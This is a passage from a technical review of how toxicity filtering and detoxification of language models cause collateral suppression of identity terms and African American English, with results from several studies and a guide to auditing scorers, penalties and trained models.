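Research on removing dangerous knowledge shows more clearly where collateral losses fall, because it usually measures the effect on a closely related harmless subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the harmless neighbour. They removed medical documents from the training data, then at regular intervals trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. This reverses the loss as IF-Guide does, but for whole documents. The table shows the rise in loss relative to an unfiltered model, for models with about one billion parameters.

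| Method | General web text | Biology questions | Medical questions (the target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering plus penalty | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

All of the methods substantially raised the loss on biology but barely changed the loss on general text. The general text consisted of documents that had passed the medical filter, so, like IF-Guide's fluency tests, it excluded anything the classifier had wrongly flagged. A developer who measured loss only on general text would conclude that none of these methods did much harm.

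The results also suggest that penalties do not always cause more collateral damage than skipping. The penalty suppressed medicine more than token filtering did and harmed biology less, except in the smallest models, where it harmed biology slightly more. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models have not yet learned to represent the two subjects separately. It is unknown whether large models separate insults from identity terms as well as they separate medicine from biology, and they could do so only if the training data made the distinction learnable.

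*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the same pattern. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other subjects.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows how suppression can affect a model's responses to a single word. After several methods had been used to make a model forget a set of facts, it was asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". With one method, RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten when the word was capitalized, as if it had learned to react to the token itself. With another, which trains a model to move away from its original answers, its responses were badly degraded with or without the capital letter. With two newer methods, it answered all ten fluently, though one of these methods had left much of the unwanted knowledge in place. Ten questions are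 a small sample, but an average over thousands of ordinary texts could hide this kind of fault.

### Errors in the marks

All these methods depend on marking the right tokens. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that correct token labels substantially improve the balance between forgetting and keeping knowledge, while a forgetting penalty on ordinary structural words can damage the model's general language ability. In practice, correct labels are expensive or unavailable, so developers estimate them.

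Influence scores are shaky estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple keyword matching beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. IF-Guide's low toxicity shows that its marks carry useful information, but not that each marked token contributed to toxicity. Coalson and colleagues themselves found that some high-scoring documents consisted mostly of repeated tokens. Penalizing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would have shown how much of the effect depends on the scores.

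Other methods compare two models' predictions. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TOSS, which uses one reference model trained on harmful answers and another trained on useful ones. TOSS skips the 10 percent of tokens for which the harmful model's predictions are most superior to the useful model's. The researchers used it to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data, then had GPT-4o compare the model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. TOSS won 87.5 percent of the comparisons on a safety test and 68.4 percent on a usefulness test. SEAL, which discards whole examples, won 68.8 and 57.4 percent.

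TOSS is good evidence that skipping tokens can preserve more useful training data than discarding whole examples. But if the harmful answers mention Muslims more often than the useful ones do, the first reference model will predict "Muslim" better and TOSS will tend to skip the word. The second reference model is meant to limit such errors, and usefulness fell sharply without it. However, it protects an identity term only if the useful answers contain enough harmless examples of that term. Li and colleagues report no results by social group.

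Marking the tokens that are hardest to predict could be worse for dialects. *Surprise Masking* (2026) skips these tokens during training to keep private information out of a model. This preserves more data than discarding every record that contains one, which left only 293 records in one experiment. But language models such as GPT-2 predict AAE much worse than mainstream English, so a toxicity method that chose tokens this way would probably mark a larger share of AAE text.

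Context can correct some of these errors. Rathi and Radford's token classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing. The same approach could help a toxicity classifier distinguish "Those Muslim idiots" from "Those Muslim families", but IF-Guide would still penalize "Muslim" in the first phrase if it automatically marked the words next to "idiots".

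Rathi and Radford note that the words in toxic text also appear in text that isn't toxic. Even if a classifier marks toxic text accurately, skipping or penalizing those words there changes how the model predicts them in other text, unless the preceding words make clear whether the text is toxic. This is less of a problem for medicine, because most medical terms rarely appear outside medical text, so a model can lose them without losing much else.

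## Methods that correct which words are blamed for toxicity

A token penalty can be no fairer than the choice of tokens it penalizes. Researchers have tried to improve that choice by asking people to highlight the words that make a text toxic, and by replacing a word and measuring how much the toxicity score changes. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. It is still good evidence that word-level information can reduce bias against identity terms, but these methods help speakers of African American English much less.

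### Words that people highlighted

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average post.

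The highlights served to train a classifier's attention, the weights that set how much each token contributes to its picture of the whole post. Mathew and colleagues averaged the workers' highlights and converted them into target weights that add up to 1. In normal posts, every token got the same target weight. The classifier then had to predict the label and also match the target weights:

loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

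They set λ to 100. If people highlight "idiots" but not "Muslim", this second term should discourage the classifier from relying on "Muslim".

Three scores measure the remaining bias, each comparing a different set of posts. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated each score for ten groups and combined the ten results with an average that gives extra weight to the worst. The table covers BERT and BiRNN, an older type of network.

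| Posts compared | BERT, labels only | BERT with highlights | BiRNN, labels only | BiRNN with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and harmless posts that both mention the group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
| Toxic posts that don't mention the group, harmless posts that do | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.662 | 0.636 |
| Toxic posts that mention the group, harmless posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.674 |

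The middle row matters most for collateral suppression, because a low score there means the classifier confuses harmless posts about a group with abuse. Given a harmless post about a group and an abusive post, BERT rated the harmless one as more toxic roughly 25 percent of the time with highlights, down from 29 percent without them. BiRNN got worse on the same measure, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every bias score. The differences in the bottom row are so small that they could be noise, and there are no repeated runs to check them against.

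The highlights often contain identity terms. "Moslems" was one of the three most common content words in the highlights for hateful posts, and "white" was one of the top three for offensive posts. These terms help explain the labels, since a post is hateful when it attacks a group. Mathew and colleagues credit the group terms in the highlights with reducing the bias. A classifier can learn from normal posts that the same terms are also used harmlessly, but a developer who penalized every highlighted token would penalize the names of groups.

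### Better explanations without fairer scores

A later experiment varied how strongly the highlights guide the classifier. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on the same dataset with a slightly different attention loss and raised that loss's weight from 0 to 100. Of the tokens that BERT's attention picked out, the share that people had highlighted rose from 27 to 94 percent.

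The bias scores hardly changed. The score for false alarms on harmless posts about a group went from 0.7170 to 0.7192, and the score for posts that all mention the group from 0.7165 to 0.7157. Neither change was larger than the differences the researchers saw between repeated runs with the same settings.

One likely reason is that they trained only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the parts of the network that each compute their own set of weights. The other 143 could keep using identity terms. Mathew and colleagues tried training up to twelve heads in BERT's last layer, which may be why they saw a larger effect.

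A word can also receive high attention without leading the classifier to label a post toxic. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the trained head put 99 percent of its attention on the slur, and the classifier still correctly labeled the post harmless. A developer who treated high attention as a sign of toxicity would have penalized that word.

Eilertsen and colleagues also reprint the BiRNN score of 0.636, a decline, as 0.691, which would be an improvement. One of the two tables must contain an error, so the BiRNN result is weak evidence either way. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. Two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts on which the new classifier disagreed with the label, and considered 335 of the labels problematic. Reviewing only disagreements favors the classifier, but the result still casts doubt on about 17 percent of the test set. Researchers continue to use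 the dataset. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), for example, evaluates a newer classifier's accuracy, bias and explanations on it.

All of these bias scores are also limited as guides for training a language model, because an AUC depends only on the order of the classifier's scores, whereas a toxicity reward depends on their size. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to every toxic post, 0.4 to every harmless post about gay people and 0.05 to every other harmless post. All three AUCs would be perfect. But if a language model were rewarded for low scores with β = 0.1, as in the sentence-reward experiment, the best policy would make harmless text about gay people about 33 times less likely relative to other harmless text.

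### Replacing a word and measuring the change

Word swaps don't need human highlights. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, hide one word in a sentence and have a masked language model such as BERT suggest likely replacements. A toxicity classifier f scores the original sentence and the altered ones. The difference, averaged over the replacements and over all the sentences that contain the word, is the word's average treatment effect (ATE):

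ATE(w) = average over sentences s containing w of [ f(s) − average over replacements w′ of f(s with w′ in place of w) ]

Their example is a sentence that calls people of one gender stupid, which Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.92. Replacing the gender word with the word for the other gender lowered the score to 0.90, and replacing it with "many" lowered it to 0.86. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" lowered the score to 0.04, and replacing it with "beautiful" lowered it to 0.06.

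| Word replaced | Original score | Average after replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gender word | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| "Stupid" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

A method that only counts which words appear in toxic sentences would attribute the toxicity to both words, because they appear in the same sentence. The swap attributes nearly all of it to the insult. The best argument for working at the level of words is that a score for the whole sentence doesn't show which word made it toxic.

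The averages for identity terms were also low. Madhavan and colleagues used three classifiers, for abuse, hate and offensive language, and took the highest of the three effects for each word. The results were 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim", 0.05 for "Black", 0.00 for "Hindu", −0.01 for "African" and −0.06 for "Hispanic".

### Training a language model on the word effects

Madhavan and colleagues stored the effects in a lookup table and used them to detoxify two small language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and Meta's OPT with 350 million. Each model wrote about 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, and training penalized the model according to the effects of the words it used. A sentence's score is the sum of its words' effects in one version and the largest single effect in the other.

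The second version is well suited to identity terms that appear beside an insult. In "Those Muslim idiots moved in", the score would come entirely from "idiots", whereas IF-Guide would also mark "Muslim" just because it is next to a high-scoring word.

After non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the probability that at least one of 25 completions was toxic fell from 0.237 to 0.120 for OPT and from 0.179 to 0.108 for GPT-2. After toxic prompts, the probability changed little, going from 0.770 to 0.717 for OPT and from 0.749 to 0.757 for GPT-2 when counting only the text the models added.

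Unlike most studies of token-level penalties, this one checked for a loss gap by measuring how much the loss rose on BOLD sentences that mention protected groups. The rise was smaller than DeepMind had reported for its detoxified models. This is encouraging, but the DeepMind models were larger and trained differently, and a method that barely reduces toxicity after toxic prompts may also do little damage. A comparison between methods that reduce toxicity by the same amount would be more convincing. The study did not test AAE.

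A lookup table also loses the context that each swap takes into account. It keeps only the average, so a word has the same score wherever it appears. "Ass" would get the same score when used as an insult and when used as a pronoun, as in "I saw his ass yesterday".

### A limit on the blame for identity terms

In a companion paper, *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) try to prove that swaps protect words that are merely associated with toxicity. They show that the ATE of such a word is at most 0.25 under certain assumptions.

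The proof uses a very simple classifier. A word's score is p, the share of sentences containing it that annotators labelled toxic, and a sentence's score is the highest score among its words. There are two assumptions:

- The replacement word scores lower than the worst word in the rest of the sentence.
- Whenever a sentence with the identity term is labelled toxic, some other word in it scores higher than the identity term.

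In a toxic sentence, the worse word then determines the score both before and after the swap, so the effect is zero. In a harmless sentence, removing the identity term can lower the score by p at most. Since a share 1 − p of the sentences are harmless,

ATE ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25

For "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, counting alone would give a score of about 0.58, while the upper limit for the ATE is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. This limit is much lower than the counting score but still far from zero, and it is highest for terms that are toxic in about half their uses.

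The second assumption is the doubtful one, because it fails when annotators label a harmless sentence as toxic. Such a sentence may contain no word worse than "gay". If a fifth of the sentences with "gay" were like this, removing the word could lower the score by up to 0.58 in those sentences too, and the limit would rise from 0.24 to 0.36. The proof therefore assumes that much of the label bias that causes the problem is absent.

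### Results by group and classifier

Madhavan and Wadhawan also calculated the effects for seven trained classifiers on two datasets. The table shows the results for four of the classifiers on the first dataset. Each cell gives the classifier's score for the term, followed by the term's ATE.

| Classifier | African | Black | Female | Gay | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.201, 0.099 | 0.300, 0.108 | 0.270, 0.167 | 0.470, 0.167 | 0.166, 0.011 |
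| Gradient boosting | 0.225, 0.052 | 0.335, 0.071 | 0.225, 0.000 | 0.653, 0.204 | 0.225, 0.020 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.460, 0.002 | 0.510, 0.047 | 0.444, 0.004 | 0.657, 0.107 | 0.615, 0.000 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.000, 0.160 | 0.000, 0.097 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.993, 0.165 | 0.000, 0.000 |

Every ATE is below 0.25 on both datasets, even though the proof doesn't cover these classifiers. The improvement is greatest for "gay", the term the classifiers treated worst.

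However, part of the apparent improvement is not a reduction in bias. Gradient boosting scored "African", "female" and "Hispanic" at exactly 0.225, and on the second dataset it scored all five terms at 0.269. This looks like a default score for any text without informative words. The ATE is a difference between two scores, so the default cancels out. For "female", the fall from 0.225 to 0.000 probably removed only the default. For "gay", the original score was about 0.43 above the default and the ATE is 0.204, so roughly half of the excess remained.

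Swapping words can also increase the toxicity attributed to a term. The neural network scored "African" at 0.000, but the term's average treatment effect (ATE) was 0.160. All the network's scores were close to 0 or 1. Madhavan and Wadhawan suspect overfitting on the second dataset, where the neural networks behaved similarly.

### Biased effects from a biased classifier

An ATE measures a word's effect on the classifier's score, which can be very different from its effect on a reader. If a classifier wrongly raises the score of "My aunt is gay" from 0.05 to 0.45, replacing "gay" with "tall" or "kind" will show an effect of 0.40. The measurement is accurate, but the classifier is still wrong about the word. Both papers acknowledge that they depend on biased classifiers, and neither claims to have removed the problem completely.

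Averaging over sentences can make the error look smaller than it is. A sentence that already contains a bad insult has a score near 1, so an identity term can barely raise it. Suppose the effect of "gay" is 0.40 in harmless sentences and zero in toxic ones, and 58 percent of the sentences are toxic. The ATE is then 0.17. An auditor who saw only this average would underestimate the error in harmless sentences by more than half. A language model trained on the lookup table would be penalized 0.17 for the word in every sentence.

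The measured effect also depends on which replacements the masked language model suggests. If it suggests "lesbian" and "bisexual" for "gay", and the classifier overrates the toxicity of all three, the measured effect shrinks even though the classifier is no fairer. To test the method's stability, Madhavan and colleagues repeated the calculation with another masked language model and found that the effect changed by more than 0.2 for only 2 percent of tokens. But the effects they report for identity terms are no larger than 0.11, so a term's effect could double without exceeding that threshold.

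### Automated corrections for words and for dialect

Zhou compared corrections for biased words with corrections for dialect, using 86,000 tweets from the second of the two collections Sap and colleagues examined. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT.

In one method, Zhou trains the toxicity classifier alongside a simpler one whose only input is a known source of bias, such as the number of swear words in a tweet. Training fits their combined prediction to the toxicity labels. Since the simple classifier already accounts for whatever swear words predict, training pushes the main classifier less towards learning the same association. Zhou then discards the simple classifier. For dialect, the simple classifier's only input is the set of estimated probabilities that a tweet is in African American English or each of three other varieties.

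Another method removes training examples without requiring anyone to identify a bias first. It tracks how confidently the classifier predicts each example's label during training, then trains a new classifier on only the hardest third or the easiest third. The idea is that hard examples are less likely to contain simple shortcuts.

The table gives the share of harmless tweets that each classifier flagged as toxic. A dash means that Zhou did not report the figure.

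| Training method | Tweets with swear words | Tweets with identity terms | Tweets in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| Corrected for swear words | 43.7% | 14.0% | – |
| Corrected for swear words, slurs and identity terms | 44.6% | 11.2% | – |
| Corrected for dialect | – | – | 16.1% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 62.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Easiest third of the tweets | 60.3% | 5.9% | 19.5% |
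| Toxic labels on AAE tweets corrected by translation | – | – | 12.7% |

The correction for swear words removed about a third of the false alarms on swearing, but the same kind of correction for dialect removed less than a twentieth of those on AAE. The classifier corrected for swear words also made more mistakes on identity terms, perhaps because it relied more on other words that often appear in abuse. The classifier trained on the easiest third of the data gave the fewest false alarms on identity terms but the most on AAE, so a developer who tested only identity terms might have chosen the worst classifier for AAE speakers.

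The test also included slurs and outdated names for groups, but the percentages are all consistent with only 14 harmless tweets in that category, which is too few to compare methods.

### Correcting labels by translation

For the last row of the table, Zhou relabelled AAE tweets marked toxic if a classifier found their GPT-3 translations harmless. GPT-3 had only four example pairs to work from. The relabelling changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12 percent. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent of them on average.

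The new labels also narrowed the gap between Black and white authors on tweets whose authors had stated their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6 percent of tweets by Black authors and 7.2 percent of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. The correction for dialect left the rate for Black authors almost unchanged. Training on the hardest third of the examples raised the ratio to 1.84, despite reducing false alarms on AAE. Relabelling lowered it to 1.53, with rates of 10.6 and 6.9 percent. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is error.

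Zhou warns against using the translations in a real system, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can itself add toxic language. GPT-3 correctly translated an invitation to retweet "if you fuck with this" as "if you like this", but a translator that softens language could also make real abuse sound polite. The 16 percent of changes that the researchers disagreed with may include such cases.

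Still, the method is right to rewrite the whole tweet. An AAE tweet and its mainstream translation mean the same thing, so they should have the same label. Zhou points out that this reasoning doesn't hold for identity terms, because replacing one group with another changes the meaning. A sentence that repeats a stereotype about Jews may be merely odd if it names Norwegians, and a fair classifier should score the two differently.

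### Why a word swap can't isolate a dialect

The sentence "I ain't bothering nobody" shows why single swaps fail for dialect. Suppose a classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.40 to any sentence with a feature of AAE and 0.05 to its mainstream equivalent.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| I ain't bothering nobody | 0.40 |
| I'm not bothering nobody | 0.40 |
| I ain't bothering anybody | 0.40 |
| I'm not bothering anybody | 0.05 |

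Replacing "ain't" alone leaves "nobody" as a second negative, and replacing "nobody" alone leaves "ain't". Neither swap changes the score, although the dialect raises it by 0.35, so a lookup table built from the effects of single swaps would show no bias.

Changing several words in different combinations, as SCAR does with the Shapley value, would detect the effect here and give each word a share of 0.175. But that doesn't help with "She at the library", where the AAE feature is a missing word. A masked language model could swap "at" for "left" or "loves", but that changes the meaning as well as the grammar. The auditor would have to insert "is", which a method that only replaces existing words can't do.

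Real classifiers are less extreme than this example, and swaps will detect some dialect words, such as "finna". But Sap and colleagues' word-removal test and the reward model studies suggested that much of the bias against AAE doesn't come from single words, so word-level corrections miss it.

### Detoxifying and debiasing during generation

The methods so far correct a classifier or the scores it produces. Yang and colleagues, whose tests of older detoxification methods found wider gaps between genders, instead built a method that reduces toxicity and bias together while a model writes. The method, UDDIA, tries to make the next token reveal as little as possible about an attribute a, such as gender or toxicity. It measures this with the mutual information between them:

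I(token; a) = Σ p(a) × KL[ p(token | a) ‖ p(token) ]

KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the sum covers the possible values of a. For gender, UDDIA sets p(a) to one half for both male and female, which pulls the model towards words that fit both equally well. For toxicity, it sets the probability of "toxic" close to zero, which pulls the model only towards non-toxic text.

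During generation, UDDIA makes small changes to some of the network's parameters. To reduce gender bias, it makes these changes only at tokens where the predicted words are much closer to one gender's vocabulary than to the other's. To reduce toxicity, it makes them at every token and uses PPLM's classifier. If the finished text's perplexity is too high, UDDIA generates the text again and changes fewer layers.

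Yang and colleagues tested the combination on GPT-2 Large with 175 prompts that contain a gendered word. They paired each prompt with a copy that swapped the word for its counterpart. They included DExperts, which steers a model during generation, for comparison.

| Method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity gap between genders | Toxicity gap between genders (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 5.50 | 20.6 |
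| DExperts | 19.7% | 6.26 | 20.0 |
| UDDIA, debiasing only | 40.0% | 3.41 | 30.9 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 28.3% | 2.84 | 24.6 |
| UDDIA, both | 10.0% | 3.10 | 15.4 |

The combined method produced the least toxic text and the smallest toxicity gap between groups, so detoxification doesn't have to widen that gap. It also narrowed the perplexity gap, but detoxifying alone narrowed it slightly more, so the debiasing isn't the cause. The gap may have narrowed mainly because generation restarts whenever the text is too disfluent. Perplexity was measured on text the model wrote, so it can't show whether the model became worse at predicting harmless sentences about women. The method is also slow, taking 0.70 seconds per token compared with 0.05 for plain GPT-2.

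The combined test covers only gender, and extending it to AAE would be difficult. UDDIA learns to recognize a group's vocabulary from a list of seed words, and represents a text by averaging the embeddings (numerical representations) of its tokens. Gendered words are easy to list, but a word list can't capture an AAE feature such as leaving out a verb, and averaging the embeddings discards word order.

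## How to audit a model for collateral suppression

An auditor has to test the scorer (the classifier or reward model behind the penalty), the penalty and the trained model separately. The language model may not learn all of the scorer's errors, and the penalty can also lower the probability of words that nobody marked. An audit that looks only at individual words misses much of the bias against African American English, as does correcting a scorer word by word.

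| Test | Access needed | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score labelled texts | The scorer | Harmless texts about a group that score too high | Whether the language model learns the error |
| 2. Trace the penalty | Training code or logs | Penalties on harmless identity terms and AAE | Damage to words that carry no penalty |
| 3. Compare losses before and after | Both models' probabilities | Worse prediction of harmless text | What the model writes when left to itself |
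| 4. Count words and grammar in outputs | The model's outputs | Terms and constructions that disappear | Whether the remaining uses are natural or respectful |
| 5. Ask speakers and group members | Outputs and paid readers | Unnatural, demeaning or off-topic text | Rare effects, because samples are small |
| 6. Test refusals | The finished product | Harmless requests that the model turns down | Poor answers that aren't refusals |

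A developer can run all six tests. Outsiders auditing a closed product can usually run only the last three, plus the first if the scorer is public.

### Testing the scorer

The auditor needs texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Some of these mention a particular group, and the rest are the "background". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defined the three AUCs that Mathew and colleagues later used on HateXplain. Each AUC takes pairs of one toxic and one harmless text and measures the share in which the scorer gives the toxic text the higher toxicity score.

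- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless texts that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background texts with harmless texts about the group. A low value means false alarms.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background texts with toxic texts about the group. A low value means missed abuse.

Suppose a scorer gives twelve texts these invented scores:

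| Texts | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 |
| About gay people | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.90, 0.98 |

The subgroup and BNSP AUCs are both a perfect 1. The BPSN AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, because one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order. In that pair, the harmless text at 0.70 scores higher than the toxic background text at 0.60.

If that harmless text scored 0.55 instead, all three AUCs would be 1, but harmless texts about gay people would still average 0.45, compared with 0.12 for other harmless texts. Borkan and colleagues propose the average equality gap for this case. For harmless texts, the gap is the probability that a random harmless text about the group outscores a random harmless background text, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a fair scorer gets 0. Here it is 0.5, the worst possible value.

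The equality gap also depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.5 if the harmless texts about gay people scored 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, so an auditor should report the average difference in score as well. Borkan and colleagues also describe a scorer whose scores for one group have the same average but vary more. None of their metrics detects this, although a penalty based on such a scorer would heavily penalize some of the group's harmless texts.

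All of these measures depend on correct labels. If annotators have marked harmless AAE as toxic, a scorer that repeats their mistake gets a higher AUC. Paired texts need no toxicity labels, so they are safer for testing dialect as long as the two versions don't also differ in spelling or punctuation.

An audit's results depend heavily on the test texts. *Lost in Moderation*, the audit of five commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42.3 percent of those in HateXplain. ToxiGen consists of machine-generated statements that mostly avoid slurs. Google's service did much worse on ToxiGen, where it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of those 200 were false alarms.

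Hartmann and colleagues also found that swapping identity terms generally changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Auditors who swap terms should therefore use harmless sentences, or at least report results for the two kinds separately.

Some services return a yes-or-no flag instead of a score. For these, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, use a ratio:

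speech suppression = share of harmless texts about the group that the service flags / share of all harmless texts that it flags

If a service flags 12 percent of harmless texts about disabled people and 8 percent of all harmless texts, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services on seven datasets, two of them about films and television programmes. Of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians had a ratio above 1. Texts about men and white people also drew extra false alarms, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show a bias against minorities, and the auditor has to compare groups. The ratio also doesn't show how large the problem is, since 0.2 percent against 0.1 percent gives a ratio of 2.

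The services flagged text about different groups for different reasons. Text about disability tended to be flagged for self-harm, text about LGBT people for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate or violence. An auditor who looked only at a service's hate category would miss many of the errors on text about disability.

### Tracing the penalty

A developer who uses a token-level method can log every penalty during training. The auditor samples the penalized tokens, favoring those with larger penalties, and shows each one in context to readers who speak AAE or belong to the group named. The auditor then estimates the share of the total penalty that fell on identity terms and AAE features these readers consider harmless.

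If a sample of 1,000 tokens contains 60 harmless identity terms and 50 harmless pieces of AAE grammar, about 11 percent of the penalty is misdirected. The auditor should compare this figure with how often such tokens appear in the training text. If they make up 0.5 percent of the text, they receive 22 times their proportionate share of the penalty.

When the penalty applies to a sentence or a whole answer, there are no token penalties to log, but outsiders can still estimate which words are responsible. Hartmann and colleagues did this without access to the services' internals by masking words in different combinations and calculating Shapley values, the same rule for sharing credit that SCAR uses. Of the 50 groups of similar words that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 were identity terms.

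Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and recorded a likely reason for each. Neutral sentences apparently flagged only for naming a group accounted for 27 percent of the reasons recorded for Microsoft's service and 6 percent for Perspective. Dialect accounted for 1 to 7 percent, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10 percent. The readers judged another 2 to 13 percent to be hateful after all, so the labels contain errors too. The method is slow because the queries to Perspective and Microsoft's service ran for two weeks.

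Masking words or scoring tokens one at a time cannot reveal a penalty on a missing word, as in "She at the library". To detect one, the auditor has to compare the total penalty for that sentence with the total for "She is at the library". Inspecting the penalty also cannot reveal words that lost probability only because other words were penalized. To find those, the auditor has to test the model.

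### Comparing the model before and after

The main test measures how much the model's loss differs between dialects on harmless paired texts. AAE speakers should write or check both versions of each text, using the same spelling and punctuation conventions in both.

The auditor also needs a third model as a control, given the same extra training on the same material but without the toxicity penalty. Xu and colleagues' experiment lacked this control. If the third model's loss gap is as wide as the penalized model's, the penalty isn't the cause.

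Identity terms have no exact counterparts. "My aunt is straight" doesn't mean the same as "My aunt is gay", and people write it less often, so the auditor should compare how much each loss changes rather than the losses themselves. Hartmann and colleagues limited their swaps to 34 pairs of neutral terms and mostly used short, explicit sentences, to reduce the chance that a swap would turn an ordinary remark into a stereotype. These choices make the comparison cleaner but the sentences less like real text.

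An auditor should not use a toxicity score to decide which test texts are harmless. Coalson and colleagues did this when they tested the fluency of models trained with IF-Guide. In an invented example, the scorer overrates 300 of 1,000 harmless AAE texts and 50 of their 1,000 mainstream versions, and detoxification raises the loss by 1.0 on overrated texts and by 0.1 on the rest. The average loss then rises by 0.37 on the AAE texts and 0.145 on the mainstream ones, but if the auditor excludes the overrated texts, both averages appear to rise by only 0.1.

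| Texts tested | Rise in loss, AAE | Rise in loss, mainstream | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless texts | 0.370 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| Only those with low toxicity scores | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

People should decide which texts in the audit are harmless, without seeing the toxicity scores. Filtering by those scores removes exactly the texts that the penalty damaged, so the measured gap disappears.

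Averages can hide damage even in a well-chosen test set. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves that a filter can make a text almost impossible for a model to produce while barely raising the text's loss per token. An auditor should therefore also report the change in each text's total log-probability, with separate figures for the worst-affected tenth.

### How many texts an audit needs

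Many tests have right and wrong answers, such as whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Mire and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average when they translated a benchmark into AAE. Suppose that an auditor wants to detect a fall from 80 to 76 percent, using different texts for each dialect. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the number of texts per dialect is

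n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24] / (0.80 − 0.76)² ≈ 1,680

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

With paired texts, the auditor can ignore every pair that the model gets right in both dialects or wrong in both, because those pairs say nothing about the difference. Let D be the share of pairs where the model is right in only one dialect, and d the difference in accuracy. The number of pairs is roughly

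n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

If the model answers correctly only in mainstream English for 7 percent of pairs and only in AAE for 3 percent, D is 0.10 and the auditor needs about 480 pairs. If success in one dialect were independent of success in the other, D would be 0.344 and the auditor would again need 1,680 pairs. Pairing helps because some questions are hard, and others easy, in any dialect.

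Mire and colleagues tested 1,843 items with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a difference of about 2 points if D is 0.10. This fits their results, in which four reward models each lost 2 points and only one of the losses was statistically significant. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they tested 17 models. Auditors who test many groups or models need a stricter threshold too, and therefore more texts.

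The sample sizes refer to independent texts. Twenty-five continuations of one prompt, or five ratings of one answer, provide less information than the same number of separate prompts. An auditor who wants separate results for eight identity groups needs enough texts for each group.

### Counting identity terms and AAE in free text

A model can predict other people's sentences about gay people well and still rarely write such sentences itself. The fourth test therefore counts how often identity terms and AAE features appear in text that the original and detoxified models generate freely.

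The prompts determine how many answers an audit needs, and so whether it is feasible. If the original model mentions Muslims in 1 of every 1,000 answers to general prompts, detecting a fall by half in the penalized model takes about 47,000 answers from each. If the prompts make the subject more likely to come up, and 20 percent of the original model's answers mention Muslims, about 200 answers from each are enough to detect a fall to 10 percent. But a prompt that names the group makes the word easier to produce, and can hide a drop in how often the model mentions the group in answers to open prompts. A good set of prompts includes open ones ("Describe a family on your street"), ones that name a group, and ones written in African American English.

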